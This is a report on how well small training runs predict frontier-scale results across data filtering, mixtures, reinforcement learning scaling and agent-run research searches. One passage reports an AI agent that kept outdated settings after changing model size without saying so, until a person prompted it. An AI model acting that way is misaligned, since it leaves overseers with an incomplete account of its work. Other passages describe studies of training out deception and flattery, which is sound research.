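Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also added junk to the unfiltered pool, including web pages with their words in random order. This hurt the smallest model, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the unfiltered pool alone. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model with enough capacity can learn something from it. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful. In a brief check of web pages on four exam subjects, pages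 supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already studied models that match images to captions and argued, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, that the right filter depends on compute. A filter that kept 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs raised average accuracy by 7.5 points in a run of 128 million samples. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 32 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

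### A crossover at 10³⁰ FLOPs

To estimate when unfiltered text would win at full scale, Mohri and colleagues compared the raw pool with RefinedWeb on larger samples. They looked for the shortest run in which the raw pool beat the best loss RefinedWeb gave at any run length. For the model with a billion parameters, the results were roughly as follows:

| Size of raw pool | Epochs needed | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
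|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 670 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

With a data pool 15 times larger, the rankings took about 150 times as much compute to reverse. Larger models reached this crossover in fewer epochs, and a model with 80 million parameters had no crossover on the largest pool.

They then extrapolated to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter (a ratio taken from DeepSeek-V4) or four epochs. Under either assumption, each model size gives one pool size and one amount of compute at which the raw pool starts to outperform filtered data. A straight line through these points on log-log axes puts the crossover for the full pool near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

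That is about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute and would cost about $1.9 trillion at the prices used earlier. Mohri and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that filters fail in today's frontier models. They cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the limiting factor.

The forecast is also a very long extrapolation from small runs. Each run used eight H200 chips for at most three days, so none can have used much more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The lines fit very well, but each line rests on at most five points because the study had only five model sizes, and some of the underlying crossovers were extrapolated from shorter runs. The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance, because at 10³⁰ FLOPs the first implies a model with 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs, while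 the second implies one with 170 trillion parameters trained for four.

The full archive also contains a larger share of duplicates than a small sample does, so it has less unique text than its size suggests. The experiments used only dense models and no synthetic text.

In these figures, the compute needed to reach the crossover grows roughly as the square of the pool size. If that relation holds, a run the size of Grok 4's would reach the crossover with a raw pool of about 5 trillion tokens. A developer with a limited supply of raw text could therefore face this problem at much lower compute than one with the whole web. Forethought cites the study as an example of an improvement whose gain may shrink as compute grows, which is fair as long as the supply of text doesn't grow too.

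### How much to keep

Developers can also loosen a filter gradually as compute grows, and how strict it is matters well below 10³⁰ FLOPs. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on different selections. The best share to keep was the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³. The trend held even in runs with no repeated text, which is further evidence that larger models benefit from variety itself.

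If the trend continued in a straight line, keeping everything would become the best choice at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than 1% of Grok 4's compute. But the scaling runs stopped at 6 × 10²¹, so even the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation. One of the two starting pools had also already passed the RefinedWeb rules, so keeping everything in it would still mean training on filtered text. A strict ranking may stop helping long before light cleaning does.

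The filter still helped in the largest test, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Keeping the top 10% of the RefinedWeb text raised the average benchmark score from 63.3 to 66.5. In the scaling runs, Mizrahi and colleagues found that a model trained without the filter needed 4.7 times as much compute to match one trained with it. Some of the filter's advantage comes from choosing text to suit the tests, since the score in the large test was 65.0 when they selected text for a different set of benchmarks.

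### How often small runs pick the better dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small runs mislead developers in ordinary choices between datasets, which a reversal under heavy repetition doesn't show. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets that differed in source, deduplication and filtering. They used three random seeds, and all the runs used 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 H100 hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

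For each of 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions based on models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the pairs, and each such run takes about 2% of the large run's compute.

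Some of the errors probably come from near-ties between datasets. Scores on most tests could vary by as much as two points between repeated billion-parameter runs on the same dataset, so even the large models don't always show which dataset is better.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend across several model sizes and extrapolating it. None was more accurate than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same total compute. This is surprising, because only a trend can predict that one dataset will overtake another. The trends often crossed, though it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Fitting a curve to each dataset apparently added enough error to cancel out the benefit of seeing its slope. That might change over a longer range of compute, where there is more room for real crossings.

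The choice of metric made a large difference. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which dataset is better. The probability they give to the correct answer is more informative. With that measure, small runs using 0.01% of the large run's compute could predict the better dataset over 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests. Accuracy on two mathematics tests stayed almost unpredictable. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that tiny runs tend to be inaccurate guides for choosing mathematics and code data.

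### The learning rate can decide the winner

That study used the same training settings for every dataset at each model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers will tune the settings of the final run to suit the chosen dataset. The paper compares a dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version, using a model with 125 million parameters. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking.

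They then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the ranking with that of larger models, which they had tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75 (1 means identical order). At much lower rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. They recommend a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.000001, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

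Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

−η × A + η² × B

where A measures how well the update suits the test text and B depends on the curvature of the loss. The first term dominates when η is very small, so the ranking depends on A. At ordinary learning rates, B can reverse it. A model trained this way learns little, but the aim is only to rank the datasets.

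The method doesn't account for the problem that Mohri and colleagues studied. A largely measures how similar the training text is to the test text, and that similarity doesn't fall when there is less training text. Wang and colleagues used each document only once and left repeated text to future work. Their test would probably favour a strict filter no matter how many times the large run had to repeat the text that remained.

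Rank correlations and the share of correctly ranked pairs measure much the same thing. The last column of this table converts one to the other, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed. The table includes *Olmix*, a study of data mixtures by Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026).

| Study | Small models | Large models | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million parameters | 1 billion | about 0.8 (converted) | 80% |
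| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70–125 million | about 770 million | below 0.75 | below 78% |
| Wang and colleagues, tiny learning rate | 70–125 million | about 770 million | above 0.92 | above 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 million | 1 billion | 0.90 | 86% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different datasets, and datasets that differ a lot are easier to rank than similar ones. None of the large models had much more than a billion parameters. The figures show that small runs are useful for choosing data for models 10 to 100 times larger, but frontier runs use over 100,000 times as much compute as it took to train the largest of these models.

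### Mixing sources

Developers also choose a mixture, the share of training text that comes from each source. Many methods find the best mixture for a small model and use it for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out that this assumes mixtures rank in roughly the same order at both sizes.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, found that repetition can make this kind of extrapolation fail even when the model size stays the same. They mixed a small, high-quality source, 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, with general web text. If the articles make up 20% of a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on each one about 17 times. In a run one sixteenth as long, it trains on each one about once, so a larger share of articles looks better than it would in the full run.

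For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the short run's best share of web text was wrong by 85 percentage points. Also using only a sixteenth of the articles restored the 17 repeats and cut the error to 10 points. When biomedical abstracts replaced the articles, the same change cut the error from 70 points to 15. But it made predictions worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. The study didn't test whether a mixture carries over to a larger model.

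Another approach is to limit repetition when choosing the mixture. Chen and colleagues developed a method for the open model Olmo 3 that lets developers cap how many times each source is repeated. Loosening that cap shifted the recommended mixture towards the most useful topics, such as software development. They also found that the mixture with the best predicted score in small models wasn't the best at a billion parameters. A mixture partway between that one and the natural proportions of the text gave better results, probably because some of the top mixture's predicted lead was due to error.

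The best mixture can also change with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) fitted a law to small mixture-of-experts models in the later stage of pretraining, when developers concentrate on high-quality text. As model size increased, the best mixture predicted by the law contained more text rich in factual knowledge and less mathematics and code.

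They tested the recommendation on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The average benchmark score was 49.6% with the best of many hand-designed mixtures, 51.4% with a mixture copied from small models, and 53.2% with the law's mixture. Copying from small models therefore accounted for half of the improvement, and allowing for model size accounted for the rest. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mixture at 16 billion parameters, though that is only twice as large.

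## Reinforcement learning recipes: fast early gains and low ceilings

In reinforcement learning, the recipe that improves a model fastest in a short run may be the first to stop improving it. Developers mostly apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems or code with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the optimizer makes the right ones more likely.

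A common method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is −0.5, so each right attempt gets a weight of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown quickly. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 5% as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026, used more than 1.7 times as many for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024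 and late 2026, the share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute that went to reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain the shift by saying that major gains in capability were coming from more reinforcement learning.

GPU-hours overstate how much computation reinforcement learning uses relative to pretraining, because its chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, Beam's ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining falls from 1.7 in GPU-hours to about 0.85 in FLOPs.

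### A curve that levels off

Developers usually measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off, and a power law like the one for pretraining loss describes it poorly.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how it levels off. That would cost at least $800,000 at the $2 an hour used earlier. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, tested it on 1,000 others, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

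R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice the midpoint and 94% at four times the midpoint. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

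### Two recipes that change places

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to two versions of their recipe that differ in batch size, the number of attempts used for each update. With a batch size of 768, the ceiling was 0.610, the steepness 1.92 and the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645, the steepness 1.70 and the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours. The table shows both curves, assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain of the large batch over the small one.

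| GPU-hours | Small batch | Large batch | Gain from the large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.519 | 0.353 | 0.28 |
| 8,000 | 0.579 | 0.428 | 0.26 |
| 16,000 | 0.601 | 0.527 | 0.27 |
| 32,000 | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.41 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.621 | no limit |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.637 | no limit |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. (They would cross at about 45,000 with a starting pass rate of 0.2, and at about 30,000 with 0.4.) Soon afterwards the large batch passes 0.610, and the small batch can no longer match it with any amount of compute.

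When both recipes follow power laws, a series of small runs of increasing size can show how the gain changes with scale. But here the gain stays near 0.27 from 4,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. A developer who measured it at three points in that range would conclude that the large batch wastes nearly three quarters of its compute at any scale.

### How long the run has to be

A developer could try to spot the higher ceiling before the curves cross. They could check how early this is possible by fitting a second S-curve to the large-batch curve up to some point, with the ceiling wrongly fixed at 0.610. If it fits about as well as the S-curve with the right ceiling, a run that stops at that point is too short to show which recipe will win.

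| Length of the large-batch run (GPU-hours) | Test results available for the fit | Largest error of the wrong curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 5 | 0.001 |
| 16,000 | about 11 | 0.003 |
| 32,000 | about 23 | 0.01 |

Each test covers 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems, which gives a sampling error of up to 0.004. The wrong ceiling is undetectable at 8,000 GPU-hours, doubtful at 16,000 and fairly clear at 32,000. The developer needs a run of about 1.5 to 3 times the slower recipe's midpoint, compared with 3.5 times to see the curves cross, so the fit saves some compute but still requires a large test run.

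This calculation also assumes that the S-curve is exactly right and that repeated runs give identical results. When Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The difference between the two batch sizes is 0.035, which is above that threshold.

Their main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the large batch. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the rest of the run stayed stable and followed the prediction closely as it levelled off. This is useful because a power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0. However, the curve in the table rises by only 0.016 over that second half, and the large batch had already overtaken the small one by then, so the test doesn't show that a fit can identify the better batch size while it is still behind.

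Their other extrapolations were also short, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours for variants of the recipe and from 16,000 to 45,000 for a larger model. In pretraining, developers extrapolate over several orders of magnitude.

### Ceiling or speed

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a standard recipe at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained the stable variants for longer. Some changes raised the ceiling:

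- A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, raised it by a large margin.
- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. One program generates the attempts and another does the training, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. The extra precision reduces that mismatch.
- Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, raised it from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours.

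Other changes mostly affected speed. These included how the recipe averages the loss over attempts, how it rescales the weights, and whether the chips keep generating attempts while training continues.

They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one change at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had about the same ceiling, even those with the old loss function or the less precise arithmetic. Whether a change raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. Similarly, the components of a modern transformer improve performance less together than their separate tests suggest.

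A developer who saw only this second set of tests might have dropped the precision fix, but it helped again in Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Another loss function, GSPO, had looked about as good as the chosen one but sometimes made training collapse. Restarting from an earlier point fixed the problem in the 8-billion-parameter model but not in Scout. In both cases, tests on the smaller model understated how much the choice mattered.

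A low ceiling can also come from poor tuning. The older loss function, DAPO, has a setting that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, and changing that setting moved the ceiling. The chosen loss function, CISPO, gave about the same results across a wide range of values for its own setting. Comparing CISPO with an untuned DAPO would therefore overstate CISPO's gain, just as many optimizer studies overstate gains by comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW.

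### Some successes to start from

The same recipe can do nothing for a model that never succeeds and a lot for one that sometimes does. With 16 attempts per problem and 48 problems per batch, the number of problems that give a mixture of right and wrong answers depends on the model's initial success rate:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Problems with a mixture | Such problems per batch |
|---|---|---|
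| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 10% | 81% | 39 |

In the first row, the model learns something from about one batch in 130, while in the last row it learns from most problems in every batch.

Reinforcement learning depends on the model's success rate on the chosen problems, and even a very small model can have a good one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Even the 20-million-parameter model improved substantially. So developers can test a recipe on a small model if they choose problems the model sometimes solves, although the results may not carry over to harder problems.

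One study ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining. A model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models that had seen more pretraining text also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A one-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in mathematics when reinforcement learning started from 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

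For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% at the smallest budgets to 32% at the largest. Someone who studied only small budgets would have thought reinforcement learning hardly worth doing.

Larger models also seem to have higher ceilings. Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.71 for Scout, against 0.61 to 0.645 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scout also passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. These are only two models, and they differ in more than size.

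Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gain from reinforcement learning grows strongly with scale, but calls the evidence suggestive. A clean test is difficult because reinforcement learning probably matters most for tasks unlike the training problems, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure its effect on those tasks. It is also the last stage of training, so the result depends on every earlier choice of data and training.

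Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A recipe tested on one base model may therefore work differently on another of about the same size.

A model's pass rate can also rise while the number of problems it can solve falls. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised the chance of success on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where success was rare, both measures rose. The Qwen model's success on one attempt went from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many tokens a model uses, and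 Reflection promotes Beam mainly for finishing tasks in fewer tokens, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

### Do the fits hold elsewhere?

Later studies support the general approach more than the particular curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same S-curve for a system that proves theorems. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers left out part of the data. But nobody can observe the true ceiling, so they use the fits to supplement long runs.

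Shen and colleagues could fit the S-curve reliably only for their smallest model, because the other runs ended long before levelling off. For those runs they used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues tested both shapes and found that the forecasts' reliability depended on the training problems and the kind of task. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes another law, from Tan and colleagues, in which the model's loss keeps falling as a power of compute, at a rate that depends on model size. It warns against treating either that law or the S-curve as universal.

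The choice of metric may matter more than the shape of the curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games. The average game score extrapolated badly, so they also gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their scores on the same game levels. These ratings rose steadily by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and could be forecast up to 100 times beyond the fitted range. A gap of that size means the agent with more compute wins nearly 80% of the comparisons. Elo has no upper limit, so it avoids the levelling off that makes pass rates hard to extrapolate.

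But in one of the games, the best model size did not always increase with compute. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that every task has a scaling law.

Long agent tasks are the largest gap in the evidence. Khatri and colleagues left them to future work, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test since. Small runs are also harder for these tasks. Oxford AIGI, a university group that studies AI governance, guesses in its essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that an attempt at a hard agent task may take a million tokens. A right-or-wrong mark on that attempt gives the model at most one bit of information. With a batch of 768 such attempts, every update would take 768 million tokens, however small the model. That is about 70 times as many as the mathematics recipe needs at its usual limit.

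### What the laboratories don't publish

The largest published test of a forecast used far less compute than current large runs. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, roughly 70 times the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, and Lambert says big runs use over 10,000 chips for weeks on about a million different tasks. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for outsiders and that the open research has large gaps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

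Leading developers presumably have their own curves, but outsiders don't know how well those curves predict large runs, how often the order of two recipes reverses, or how far a ceiling moves when a developer adds new tasks. The published S-curves assume a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, but a frontier developer can change both.

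## AI agents that screen many ideas in small runs

An AI agent can now do much of the routine work of training research. A language model edits the training code, starts a run, reads the result and chooses the next experiment, and it can repeat this hundreds of times. Screening ideas this way takes much less of researchers' time. But it helps frontier training only if the changes that do best in small runs also improve larger models, and few published searches have included a test of that.

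### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch. He gave an agent a 630-line training program and told it to lower the loss in runs of about five minutes. The agent kept and built on changes that lowered the loss, and undid the others.

Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and kept about 20, which Karpathy then applied to a 24-layer model. On eight H100 chips, the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to VentureBeat. Kahn (2026) gives the same totals in *The Karpathy Loop* and calls the 24-layer model "still fairly small".

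The larger model is about seven times the size of the smaller one. *d12_optimized_286m_seed1*, a 12-layer model that another team built with Karpathy's code, has 110 million parameters outside its lookup tables, and a 24-layer model with the same proportions would have about 730 million. The larger run took about 14 chip-hours, compared with 94 million for the frontier run discussed earlier.

The published result is a single figure for all 20 changes together, so it can't support VentureBeat's claim that they "transferred perfectly". It doesn't show whether each change helped the larger model, or whether the package saved as much there as it had in the small one. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* notes that this wasn't a controlled study. It also reports that the agent found a missing multiplier in a normalization step in the attention layers, which Karpathy had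 overlooked. Fixing an oversight like this probably helps at many model sizes, so it is an easy case for transfer.

After Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar project, a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. A few days before the first round, switching to a better dataset had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a larger cut than both rounds of agent search combined.

### What a five-minute run rewards

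Some changes improve results only because the run is short. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of nine agents that worked on Karpathy's task and found seven improvements in about 75 experiments. One of them widened the model, increasing it from 50 to 94 million parameters. A developer can use that result to choose the best model size for five minutes of training on one H100 chip, but not for three months on a cluster.

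Another improvement shortened the attention window in some layers. The chip could then fit 2.2% more training steps into the five minutes, and the loss fell by 0.0004 bits per byte. The agents confirmed this gain with a second random seed. It may be real, but MiniMax found that windowed attention hurt performance on long texts and multi-step tasks, which a short test of loss doesn't cover.

The best batch size may also differ between small runs and larger ones. Karpathy's agent began one overnight session by halving the batch, because this had helped in an earlier session. A month before, Karpathy had sped up training of the larger model by raising its batch to a million tokens.

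Ideas from short runs can still be useful in longer ones. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, had several agent systems search for nine kinds of efficiency, such as fewer parameters or less memory, in ten-minute runs with one random seed. They gave the collected discoveries to a new search, which could combine, modify or drop them, and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at equal FLOPs, and its error on unseen text was 2% lower. The model was about the same size as the original, so the experiment tests only whether ideas transfer to longer training. Because the second search could drop ideas that didn't work, the result doesn't show that every idea transferred.

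The same study is relevant to a complaint, reported by Kahn, that autoresearch had merely rediscovered older methods for automatic tuning. The study compared seven systems, and one of these older methods, which could only adjust a fixed list of settings, came last.

Agents also don't reliably retest their settings when the scale changes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. Training on blended pairs of images had hurt the small model by 0.68 percentage points, but it helped the larger one by 0.77. The agent kept its old settings without saying so until a person told it to check them. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, which may explain the reversal better than size does.

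### An architecture tested at two sizes

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested an agent-designed architecture in a larger model with a proper baseline. They used sixteen agents, all running GPT-6 Astra but each given a written background in a different field. The agents started from a recent design, Gated DeltaNet-2, and looked for a better form of linear attention, which stores earlier text in a running total of fixed size.

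The agents trained and scored 63 candidates, each with about 150 million parameters. The winner adds a second, smaller memory that gives the same information to every query. It updates this memory first, so the main memory stores only what is left over. Liu and colleagues then trained the winner and the baseline with 1.3 billion parameters. At each size, they used equal FLOPs for both designs.

| Test | Baseline, 150M | Winner, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | Winner, 1.3B |
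|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding planted items in a text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The search's winner still beat the baseline at nearly nine times the size. Measured in loss, which is the natural log of perplexity, its lead on WikiText shrank from 0.032 to 0.020. Some of that shrinkage is expected because the loss curve flattens with scale. Based on how fast the baseline improved between the two sizes, the lead was equivalent to about 18% more compute for the small model and 11% for the large one. The true figures are probably closer together, because the curve is steeper at the small end.

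The retrieval result shrank far more, mostly before anyone trained a larger model. During the search, the agents used a quick proxy for retrieval, on which the winner scored 50.0% and the baseline 28.9%. That 21-point lead fell to 4 points on the full test at the same model size, and to 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters.

The 63 small runs together took roughly as much compute as one large run. Only the winner got a larger run, so nobody knows whether one of the other 62 candidates would have beaten it at that scale.

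### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents have also searched for better ways to train models after pretraining. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the alignment research problem of training a strong model well with labels only from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

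Those experiments used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The team then tried one of the agents' top ideas, which had scored 0.78 in the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on unseen data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team doesn't report a production test of the agents' best idea, which had scored 0.97 in the small models.

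The idea may have failed for a reason other than size. It relies on the strong model's own guesses about which of two answers is better, and on the production data those guesses were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its guesses in the wrong way. They had already seen a similar failure, without any change of size, when they moved two of the agents' ideas to new datasets. The record method worked on both mathematics and code, but the other, which relied on the student's own predictions, failed on code.

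*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better transfer, but over a smaller increase in model size. AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains held. An automated audit that was not used to choose the methods also found improvement on almost every behaviour at both sizes.

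The use of several benchmarks seems to matter. When the agents worked on only one, the result didn't generalize.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. The agent searched on the large model itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether small-scale results transfer. The best set had only about 2,400 training examples, so each trial took little compute even on a frontier model. Pretraining ideas that each need a whole new run can't be screened this way.

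### The arithmetic of picking a winner

The benefit of screening depends on how many ideas it covers and how well small runs predict large ones. The following calculation illustrates this with invented correlations.

Let X be an idea's gain in a small run and Y its gain in a large one. Measure both in standard deviations from the average idea, assume that both follow a normal distribution, and call their correlation r. Then

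Y = r × X + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is everything about the large run that the small one doesn't reveal. Picking the idea with the highest X gives no information about Z, which is zero on average. The winner's expected gain in the large run is therefore

r × (the expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

where N is the number of ideas.

| Ideas screened | Winner's expected gain in the small run | In the large run, r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
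|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

A developer who screens 1,000 ideas with a poor test (r = 0.3) and picks the top scorer should expect a gain of 0.97 standard deviations, while one who screens 20 ideas with a good test (r = 0.9) should expect 1.68. The expected maximum rises so slowly with the number of ideas that the first developer would have to screen about 50 million to catch up.

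These gains are relative to the average idea, and the average idea probably makes a model worse. Karpathy's agent kept only 3% of its changes. If the average idea is one standard deviation below the baseline, the winner of 1,000 ideas at r = 0.3 barely changes the large model's performance, while the winner of 20 at r = 0.9 still improves it by 0.68 standard deviations.

Nobody appears to have measured r for ideas that agents found. Measuring it would require large runs for a representative sample of the candidates, including those that did poorly in small runs, but the published searches test only their best candidates at larger scale. For choices between datasets, the rank correlations in the earlier studies were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, but over much smaller increases in compute than the increase to a frontier run.

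A low r can come from noise in the small runs or from gains that really change with scale, and repeating the small runs reduces only the noise. The table shows r for two kinds of search, assuming that repeated runs of one idea differ by chance as much as the ideas truly differ from one another.

| Correlation of the true gains | r with one small run per idea | r with eight | r with unlimited runs |
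|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (gains carry over) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 (gains depend on scale) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

### False winners

A screen makes two kinds of error. It promotes ideas that don't deserve it, and it discards ideas that do.

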